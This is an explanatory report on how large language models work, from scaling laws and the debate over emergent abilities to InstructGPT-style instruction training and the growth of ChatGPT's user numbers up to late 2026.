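# Large language models and the sudden jump in deployed AI capability after 2022: what changed and how forecasters should read it

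## What large language models are and how they reached the public

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and be useful to people. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Researchers had worked on them for years with little public notice before the American company OpenAI put ChatGPT on the web on 30 November 2022. Within months, companies, investors and governments had changed their plans. People often say that AI "jumped" that winter, but they don't all mean the same thing by it.

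### How a model works

A manager at an online shop might have a few thousand written customer complaints and want to know what is wrong with the checkout page.

A model handles the complaints as tokens, which are chunks of text, often a whole short word or a piece of a longer one. "The checkout takes too long to load" is seven or eight tokens. OpenAI estimated in 2020 that two million tokens would cover about 3,000 pages and that all of Shakespeare would take 1.2 million (Tech Monitor, 2020).

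Pre-training is the first and broadest stage of training. A program feeds the model a stretch of text, such as "the checkout takes too", and the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The program then looks up the token that did follow, "long", and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that "long" would be slightly more probable next time. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters. The program repeats this process over a huge body of text. The model picks up whatever it learns about shops, grammar or arithmetic because that helps it predict the next token.

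Loss measures how badly the model predicts. If the model gave "long" a probability of p, the loss on that token is −ln p, which is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 3 when p is one in twenty. Developers average this over many tokens. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in training, and it grows with the number of parameters and the amount of text. More compute tends to lower the loss in a regular way, which researchers describe with formulas called scaling laws.

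After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the user steers the model with a prompt, which is the text the model is given. OpenAI (2020) described its first commercial interface as "text in, text out" and told developers that they could "program" it by giving it a few examples of what they wanted. Our shop manager would paste in three complaints, each followed by a one-line summary, and then a fourth complaint without one. The model would continue the pattern by summarizing the fourth. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, call this in-context learning, meaning that the model does a new task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters.

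Given the question "What annoys our customers about the checkout?", a model fresh from pre-training might well continue with a second question, because questions often come in lists. Post-training is a later stage that trains the model to answer. For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had people write sample conversations and rank alternative replies, then tuned the model towards the kind of reply they ranked higher.

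A reasoning model has had more post-training, largely by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with a reward for good results), and works through a problem at length before it answers. If the manager asks how much revenue the slow checkout lost last month, the model might write out pages of working, find that it counted the refunds twice, and start again before giving a figure.

An agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), defines an agentic model as a language model plus a "harness". The harness is ordinary code that writes the prompts, passes the model's output to the tools, feeds the results back to the model, and repeats the cycle without a person stepping in. The shop's agent could open the site, time the checkout, find the slow code,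 rewrite it, run the tests, and try something else if they failed. Some of an agent's ability therefore comes from the harness, and a better harness can make an old model more useful.

Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. A crude one might ask for summaries of a hundred customer complaints and give a point for each that matches an agreed summary. Serious benchmarks are much harder. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, combines nine benchmarks into an Intelligence Index that gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. One uses real programming tasks, which are graded on whether the code's maintainer would accept the change. Another contains 70 scientific research tasks, and a third contains 1,000 questions, split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Private test sets or withheld answers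 now make up 60% of the index. This is a sensible precaution, because a model that saw the answers in its training text can score well without the ability being tested. The company also adds and removes tests, so scores from different versions of the index are not directly comparable.

### The releases

| Date | Release | How people could get it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | Programmers could eventually download it |
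| June 2020 | GPT-3 | Approved developers, over an online interface; paid plans from October |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | Anyone who signed up on the website, free |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Paying ChatGPT subscribers first |
| September 2024 | OpenAI's o1-preview, the first of the reasoning models | Paying ChatGPT subscribers first |
| 2025 and 2026 | Agents come into wide use | Coding tools, then products for other office work |
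| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon | Subscribers and developers |

The models in the last row are the strongest available to the public in December 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on the index, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. The order depends on the task, and OpenAI's model came first in building interactive 3D scenes and in a test of planning for robots, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

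These systems do far more than complete text from a few examples in a prompt. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists work from testing before release that includes three working electronic devices designed from scratch, solutions to two problems in black hole physics, and a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, finished in 30 hours. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse so that Anthropic can offer it to everyone. The companies now sell the harness along with the model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announces the new models in Codex, the company's coding agent, and in a version of ChatGPT for work, as well as through the developers' interface.

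### What developers could buy before ChatGPT

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 for two years and two months before it launched ChatGPT, and the wider public took very little notice. This makes the third row of the table puzzling given the second. OpenAI opened its interface (API) to GPT-3 on 11 June 2020. By 22 September, when OpenAI (2020) announced that it had licensed the model to Microsoft, tens of thousands of people had applied to use it. Paid plans began on 1 October at $100 a month for two million tokens or $400 for ten million.

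By March 2021, more than 300 applications ran on GPT-3 and together produced 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). On 18 November 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list, and developers in the countries it served could sign up and start at once.

The two-year figure needs some qualification. In autumn 2020 the interface was still in what OpenAI described to Tech Monitor as a "limited private beta", with no date for general release. Developers also had to get each application through a review before it could go live. OpenAI listed applications that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt among the uses especially open to misuse. An outside developer who wanted to launch a free, general-purpose chatbot in 2020 would have faced a difficult review because the product would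 have been so open-ended.

Cost was a hurdle too. Murat Ayfer, who ran a free website that generated short philosophical texts with GPT-3, told Tech Monitor that visitors had entered 850,000 queries, and that at the new prices this would have come to nearly $18,000. Ayfer doubted that many uses would survive: "would you pay five or ten cents for the summary of an article?" GPT-3 cost $40 to $50 per million tokens on the two standard plans. Claude Fable 5.2, a vastly stronger model, costs $8 per million tokens that go in and $40 per million that come out. (The comparison flatters the new models somewhat, because they use far more tokens on a job. Gemini 4 Neon, which is cheaper per token than Fable, averages $6.44 and 21 minutes for each task on the Artificial Analysis index.)

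OpenAI built ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022, rather than from the GPT-3 of 2020. The gap between the model and its public release was therefore shorter than GPT-3's date would suggest, but there was still a gap. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Jan Leike, who worked on ChatGPT, said that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year before the launch. His colleague John Schulman said that the models' raw abilities did not differ substantially on standard benchmarks, but that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable".

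Staff at a company with a hit product have an incentive to call it a breakthrough, so these two are fairly believable when they call it a modest technical step. But Schulman's remark depends on the benchmarks of the day, and it is far from clear that those measured whether someone untrained in prompting could get a useful answer on the first try.

### Four things that may have jumped

A claim that AI jumped after 2022 could be about capability, access, use at work or expectations. These can change separately, as they did with ChatGPT.

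Capability is what a model can do when someone tests it under good conditions. On 27 October 2026, the leading model on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index scored 58. Three weeks later, Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 and ranked third. This would be a change in capability even if nobody outside the testing company ever used the models.

Access means who may use a model, what they pay and how much effort it takes. In November 2021, OpenAI ended the waiting list for GPT-3, which let developers on it use the model immediately but did not change the model itself. ChatGPT widened access much further, because its users did not need to be developers or to pay.

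Use at work covers both how many people and firms use AI (adoption) and what they get done with the products they have (deployed capability). A product for the shop manager's problem existed by March 2021. A company called Viable used GPT-3 to read surveys, help-desk tickets and reviews, and a client could ask in plain English what frustrated people about the checkout. Firms were therefore using GPT-3 at work well before the public reaction, though the number of applications or words per day is weak evidence of how much that use was worth to the firms that paid for it.

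A high test score does not guarantee that a model can do an employee's work well. In late 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's own test-based capability index, met the standard Epoch would apply to an employee, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). This was only one employer's standard, and others might be less demanding.

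Expectations are what people believe AI can do or will soon do, and how they think others will respond to it. Even some staff at OpenAI, which made ChatGPT, underestimated the public's appetite for it. According to a report quoted by Willison (2023), they had a betting pool on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. The company's president announced a million users within five days, ten times that guess. The betting story rests on one employee's account and concerns one company.

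Each kind of evidence on what happened after 2022 bears on only some of the four. Training experiments and benchmark records are about capability, while a firm's price list or sign-up rules are about access. A survey of companies measures use, as the survey defines it, but doesn't show whether the models got better or only became easier to buy. A controlled trial, in which researchers give an AI tool to some workers and not to others, is a good way to find out what the tool adds to a particular task, but it can't show how many workers would have started using it on their own. An executive's prediction is mainly evidence of what that executive expected, or wanted investors to expect, and the accuracy of such predictions can be judged only by scoring them later.

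User counts are the easiest measure to misread, because they depend on price and convenience as well as ability. The basic models had been on sale since early 2022, but a forecaster who saw only the million sign-ups that December could reasonably have concluded that language models had improved sharply in the autumn.

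## Why task scores can jump while training improves smoothly

Training experiments are a better guide than user counts to whether language models improve in jumps. Researchers train a family of models that differ mainly in size and amount of training text, then test each one. The loss falls smoothly as the models and training text grow, but the score on a particular task, such as adding two numbers, sometimes stays flat over a wide range and then rises sharply. Researchers have argued since 2022 about what these jumps mean.

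### The scaling law for loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion (not counting those that only convert tokens into numbers) on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. When a model had enough text, each doubling of its parameters cut the loss by about 5%. Ten times as much training compute, used efficiently, cut the loss by about 11%. The ratio of a model's depth to its width made little difference.

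At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted one formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure what comes after "the customer wanted a". The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. The third is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text.

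The constants in the original paper were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours of the dots in one of DeepMind's charts and found that the published formula fitted them badly. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had also rounded an exponent too far. The corrected version is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

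DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same amount of training compute. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the three terms of its loss come to 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132, or 2.00. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its loss is 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or 1.97, just over 1% lower. Yet Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, more than seven points better than Gopher. Most of the loss is the 1.817 that no model can remove, so a small change in the total can go with a large change in what the model can do.

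The two teams disagreed about how to use more compute. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about equally, multiplying each by a little over three. Developers had mostly followed the earlier advice, and the large models of 2020 and 2021 were too big for the amount of text they trained on. Progress could therefore come from a better balance between model size and text as well as from more compute.

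Finding the smooth curve also takes careful tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters. They could see no reliable law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, but with 256 combinations the law became accurate. Because the law describes well-tuned training runs, a badly tuned model can do much worse than it predicts.

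### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) is the standard statement of the idea that some abilities arrive suddenly. It defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack. Wei, Tay and colleagues say that such an ability therefore could not have been predicted just by extrapolating the smaller models' results.

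One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, even as training compute rose by several orders of magnitude. The score then rose sharply for the version with 13 billion parameters, which was trained with about 2 × 10^22 operations. Scores for Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10^23 operations. The ability to add and subtract four- or five-digit numbers appeared only in the largest version of GPT-3.

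The horizontal axis on these charts is compute, not time, which is easy to forget when using them to explain what happened after 2022. The GPT-3 models all date from 2020, and the jump in arithmetic is a difference between the smaller and larger ones, so it can't be assigned a date.

A forecaster could also go wrong by assuming that flat scores will stay flat. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one example, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and scores were flat across every size its developers had trained. It was reasonable to think that scaling up the same design wouldn't help. The developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and suggested a different design. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same general design, using 540 billion parameters and about eight times as much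 training compute.

Wei and colleagues said that the threshold for an ability isn't fixed, and that better training data could lower it. They also checked the loss on the correct answers for six of the emergent tasks, and found that it was already improving in small models whose scores were close to chance.

### How the scoring rule can make a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the jump usually comes from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

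| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Average wrong tokens per answer | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

From the first row to the second, the model makes three fewer errors per answer and its score rises by about 11 points. When per-token accuracy goes from 0.80 to 0.99, the score rises by almost 80 points, even though the model eliminates fewer than two more errors per answer. The effect is stronger for longer answers. With 50 tokens, raising per-token accuracy from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the score from 8% to about 60%.

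The calculation assumes that a mistake in one token has no effect on the next. This isn't true of arithmetic, where a forgotten carry can make several digits wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this, but they use the formula because its curves resemble the published ones.

Small tests and wide gaps between model sizes also make gradual improvement look sudden. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, and a researcher might then record the ability as absent. OpenAI offered four sizes of GPT-3 through its interface in early 2023, with nothing between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Even a moderately steep improvement looks like a sudden jump if nobody has tested the sizes in between.

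Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With all-or-nothing marking, they got the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. When they instead counted how many tokens would have to change to make each of the same answers correct, the models improved smoothly with size. They also wrote many more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance under all-or-nothing marking.

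Re-marking the same answers is strong evidence, since nothing about the models changed. The team's survey of BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, is weaker evidence. More than 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified there appeared under one of two scoring rules, which give credit for exactly matching the right answer or for choosing the right option. But these are among the most common ways to mark a test, so many of the cases would probably use them anyway. The team also scored LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, and the jumps disappeared.

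### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Berti and colleagues dispute that the jumps disappear, pointing to tasks such as modular arithmetic and French-English translation, where they still see breaks in the curve. Giving partial credit for arithmetic can also hide large errors. If a shop's refunds came to $4,127 and the model writes $9,127, it has three of the four digits right but is off by $5,000. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues more generally that both a score's mathematical form and whether it reflects mastery of the task matter.

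Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, have better evidence of a threshold. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens, and gave the copies 12 tests in English and Chinese. On eight tests, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of math word problems in both languages), all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

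The bend remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy on the two exams with the probability the model gave to the right option. That measure is smooth, so the way the exams were marked can't fully explain the bend. The Brier score fits their argument less well, because it also improved somewhat before the threshold. They reply that a better Brier score doesn't always mean the model is better at the task.

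The scores they report bend upward at a loss of 2.2 rather than jump, though, and climb gradually as the loss falls further. The 2.2 figure is specific to their mixture of text and their way of splitting it into tokens, and another developer's models would have a different one. Forecasters can make more use of their finding that model size hardly mattered once they knew the loss. A small model trained for longer did as well as a large one with the same loss. This would explain why Wei and colleagues' thresholds in model size kept moving.

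Some jumps may be due to chance. Most scaling charts show one training run at each size, because large runs are expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the model's starting parameters. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. As the models got bigger, the share of successful runs rose gradually. Someone who trained a single model at each size might see repeated failure and then a sudden breakthrough, while someone who used another seed might see a fairly straight line.

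The runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. They also found a minimum model size for any run to succeed, but this minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. So the size at which one series of models breaks through is poor evidence of how large a model has to be to succeed.

They got a similar result with a real language model, Qwen2.5, though in an artificial setting. They reset its last layers 80 times with different seeds, each time training it further on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When the questions made up a tenth of the mixture, some of the half-billion-parameter models scored about zero, while others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The models at zero had failed to learn to answer in multiple-choice format. The 1.5-billion-parameter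 version learned the format every time. Such a jump reflects little gain in knowledge of subjects like law or chemistry, and developers can often teach the answer format in post-training.

Neither side had won outright by November 2026, when *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviewed the dispute. The review accepts that the choice of metric explains some reported cases, but it also cites sharp transitions in continuous measures and inside models during single training runs. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal workings. This seems right. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump in a strict score does not by itself establish a sudden change in the model, which is a useful result, though weaker than their title suggests.

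### When the strict score is the right one

Someone using a model for work may care only about the all-or-nothing score. Suppose our shop manager needs a refund figure that takes ten minutes to work out by hand. Checking the model's figure takes four minutes, and if it is wrong, the manager still has to work it out by hand. If the model is right with probability q, using it takes 4 + 10(1 − q) minutes on average, so it saves time only when q is above 40%.

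If the answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability 0.90, the manager spends 10.5 minutes on the job, slightly more than without the model. At 0.95 the job takes 8 minutes, and at 0.99 it takes 5. The model improves gradually between 0.90 and 0.95, but that is enough to make it useful for a job where it was useless before, so the manager would be right to say that the AI had suddenly started working.

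The same arithmetic applies to an agent that has to get ten steps right in a row, but p^10 is too pessimistic if the agent can notice a mistake and go back. Plenty of work also doesn't need a perfect answer. Two clumsy words in a draft reply to a customer take a few seconds to fix, so the number of errors is a better guide than the share of flawless drafts. Jobs also differ in how good a model has to be before it is worth using. Smooth improvement could therefore make models suddenly useful to different users at different times, while their usefulness across the economy rises much more gradually.

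### How well task scores can be predicted

If the jumps come mostly from the scoring, they should be predictable. OpenAI tried to predict them with GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a power law to smaller models' losses on its own code and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. It also registered a prediction of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, before training had finished. According to the same report, OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of its compute.

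OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate. In the ten-token example, the logarithm of p^10 is ten times the logarithm of p, so taking logarithms removes the curve that all-or-nothing scoring introduces. This works only if the small models solve a problem occasionally, because zero has no logarithm. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and charted the results for the third easiest group. The prediction was very good for that group, but the method couldn't have predicted much about problems that no small model had ever solved, where a surprise would matter most.

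The same report gives an example of a trend that reversed. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on Hindsight Neglect, a task that asks whether a bet was a good decision regardless of how it turned out. GPT-4 did well on it, so a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been wrong even about the direction of change.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that on 18 of them (39%), the score followed a simple curve as the loss fell. A forecast from loss can fail on the other 28 in several ways. Some showed a sudden breakthrough, but on others the score got worse with scale, rose and fell, was too noisy to read, or had no trend.

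Small changes in a test can also change whether its scores follow a trend. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, went up and down in one study and followed a smooth curve in another. The first study offered fewer answer choices, among other differences. On another task, scores seemed to show no trend because the models tested had losses that were too close together. Lourie and colleagues say better techniques may fix some of this, so the 39% figure applies to one study's methods and tasks and shouldn't be read as a permanent limit.

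Du and colleagues found that the loss predicts task scores well, which seems to conflict with Lourie and colleagues' results. But Du and colleagues' main models all used the same training text, tokenization and architecture. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on different text, and found that even the choice of text for measuring the loss could reverse which models looked better. Someone comparing OpenAI's models with Google's is also comparing models trained on different text, and usually doesn't know their losses.

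Two methods from 2026 predict task scores better by using more than the average loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small neural network to forecast other models' scores. The network uses a model's scores so far and the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens, which an average would hide. Given the first 20% of a training run, it predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. The usual S-shaped curve had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. The network's 80% prediction intervals contained the actual score 77.6% of the time.

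*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model predicts each token of an expert's worked solution. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the expert's next step, so there is something to measure while the task score is still zero. The paper uses the early part of one 7-billion-parameter model's training to predict its scores after about 18 times as much compute. The typical error over ten tasks was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. The method was the most accurate on only five of the ten tasks, but on the others it was usually behind by a smaller margin.

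These are real improvements, but both teams forecast the later part of a training run from its beginning. Predicting the next generation of models is harder, and Patel and colleagues say they don't know whether their curves hold from one model size to another. They also didn't test agents. Both methods require running the model on chosen text and seeing its probabilities, so outsiders can't use them on the leading companies' unreleased models. A developer could have a decent forecast of its next model's scores while outsiders have to guess from the last release.

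All of this evidence comes from testing models, not from observing customers. Most of the experiments use models before post-training, which can make the same pre-trained model far easier to use, and none of them measures how price, waiting lists or the difficulty of writing prompts affects adoption. With a perfect scaling law, OpenAI could have predicted the loss of the model behind ChatGPT before training it, but not how many people would sign up.

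## What changed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT

ChatGPT attracted far more public attention in 2022 than GPT-3 had in 2020. Between the two releases, OpenAI built a better base model (the model as it comes out of pre-training) and trained it to follow instructions. It then released the model in a free chat interface. The price of running a model was also falling, though that matters more for the years since. Evidence on how much each change contributed comes from comparing successive products and from records of how people used them.

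### Instruction training

ChatGPT's training followed the method of an earlier OpenAI project, InstructGPT, which trained GPT-3 to do what users ask. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes that method.

The researchers first collected about 13,000 prompts, some from contractors and some that customers had typed into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models. For each prompt, such as "Write a short reply to a customer whose refund is late", a contractor wrote the answer a helpful assistant would give. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to predict these answers token by token, much as in pre-training.

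Next came a reward model. The researchers showed a contractor between four and nine replies to the same prompt, and the contractor ranked them. Nine replies give 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse reply. From these pairs the researchers trained a separate network to read a prompt and a reply and give the reply a score, r. They adjusted the network so that its scores fitted the contractors' choices under this formula:

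P(contractor prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two replies with equal scores should each win half the time. A reply that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%.

The last step was reinforcement learning. The model wrote a reply to a customer's prompt, the reward model scored it, and the training program made high-scoring replies more probable. The reward model only approximates the contractors' judgments, so too much training on its scores can produce high-scoring replies that read badly. The researchers therefore reduced the score by a penalty that grew as the model moved away from the version trained on example answers. They also mixed in some ordinary pre-training, because without it the model got worse on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French.

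For the largest model, all this took less than 2% of the compute that GPT-3's pre-training had used.

### The InstructGPT result

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Contractors judged answers to prompts from customers whose data the team had kept out of training, and preferred those of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger.

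Human raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 did better when given text before the user's request that encouraged it to follow instructions. Two of the researchers competed to find the best such text, spending an hour each, but raters still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. On tasks where the answer should have come only from text in the prompt, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

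The test could have been unfair to GPT-3, since many of the prompts came from people who were using early InstructGPT models and wrote prompts to suit them. The team repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the result hardly changed. Contractors who had produced none of the training data also preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had.

Those checks address the two most obvious objections, but some weaknesses remain. The contractors judged answers to customers' prompts without knowing what the customers wanted the answers for. Most comparisons were judged by a single contractor, and contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. They were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The customers were also very different from the million people who signed up for ChatGPT in its first days. For most of the project,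 they came off OpenAI's waiting list, which had started with the company's own employees.

The preferred answer could also be poor. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, GPT-3 replied that a pumpkin is a strong magnet. InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately, then listed some possibilities. The researchers suspected that they had caused this hedging by telling contractors to reward humility.

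### The base model

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) includes a task on which model size mattered, though InstructGPT's results could suggest that size hardly did. The task was to remove offensive words from a sentence, and the table gives each model's accuracy.

| Approximate parameters | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1% | 2.5% |
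| 6.7 billion | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.6% |

Model size mattered a great deal here, and instruction training made little difference. An InstructGPT model about the size of the one the contractors had preferred scored 2.5%, while the large GPT-3 they had liked less scored 38.5%. This is only one narrow task, but it suggests that the contractors were rewarding something other than raw ability, probably including whether the model had attempted the task at all.

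Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using results from thousands of models. They compared base models with nearly the best scores reached after post-training for the same amount of pre-training compute. The base models were already close to those scores on tests of knowledge, but far below them on hard maths problems and following instructions. The models had freely downloadable parameters, so OpenAI's own were mostly missing, and the developers differed in much besides post-training. But the pattern fits both of the 2022 results. A base model already has most of the knowledge, and post-training improves how well it carries out requests much more than it adds to that knowledge.

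ChatGPT's base model was newer and probably better than the one Ouyang and colleagues used. But as Jan Leike said, OpenAI had sold access to the same basic models for almost a year before ChatGPT. Customers had been trying instruction-trained models in the Playground for even longer. So neither a better base model nor instruction training was enough to cause the public reaction without the other changes, though both may have been necessary.

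### The chat window and the free account

A chat window lets people make a vague request and correct it afterwards. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for three cultural activities to do with teenagers and then types "10 more". The second message makes sense only if the model also receives the first. Our shop manager, unhappy with a draft reply, can type "friendlier, and mention the refund" without learning how to write prompts.

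Some customers were already using OpenAI's models for chat before ChatGPT, and chat made up about 8% of the customer prompts in one of the InstructGPT datasets. OpenAI then added a ready-made chat product and training on sample conversations at the same time, so their effects are hard to tell apart.

Free access very likely mattered a lot. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, relaying a Bloomberg report in December 2026, puts ChatGPT at over 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying ones, so about eleven in twelve pay nothing. Some of them would pay if they had to, so we can't infer from this how large a paid-only ChatGPT would have become. But most of them probably wouldn't have entered a credit card number in December 2022 to try something they had never heard of.

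Easy access alone can greatly increase a product's user count. Meta built its assistant, Meta AI, into apps such as WhatsApp and Instagram, and by the company's own count it reached a billion monthly users in 20 months, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. ChatGPT took about 44 months to reach a billion, though OpenAI uses the stricter weekly count. Few people would take Meta AI's faster growth as evidence that Meta had the better model.

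### How use grew

Headlines about ChatGPT's users often compare figures that count different things. For example, the July 2026 milestone in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) includes users of OpenAI's coding agent and other products as well as ChatGPT.

| Date | Users | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2022 | Over 1 million | People who had registered | Chatterji and colleagues |
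| Late 2023 | Over 100 million | Weekly users on consumer plans, logged in | Chatterji and colleagues |
| Late 2024 | Almost 350 million | Weekly users on consumer plans | Chatterji and colleagues |
| End of July 2025 | Over 700 million | Weekly users on consumer plans, logged in or not | Chatterji and colleagues |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million | Weekly users | BNN Bloomberg |
| May 2026 | About 1.1 billion | Monthly users, estimated by the research firm Sensor Tower | The News in Data |
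| 31 July 2026 | Over 1 billion | "Active users" of all OpenAI's products | BNN Bloomberg |
| August 2026 | 1 billion | Weekly users of ChatGPT | The News in Data |
| Late September 2026 | 1.2 billion | Weekly users | The News in Data |

All of these figures except the Sensor Tower estimate come from OpenAI. They count accounts or browsers rather than people, so someone with two email addresses can appear twice. Company counts can also be much higher than outside estimates. In May 2026, Google announced 900 million monthly users for Gemini, while Sensor Tower estimated 662 million.

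The jump in ChatGPT use began around the winter of 2022, but most of the growth came much later. ChatGPT gained roughly 100 million weekly users in its first year, 250 million in its second, and 350 million in the next eight months.

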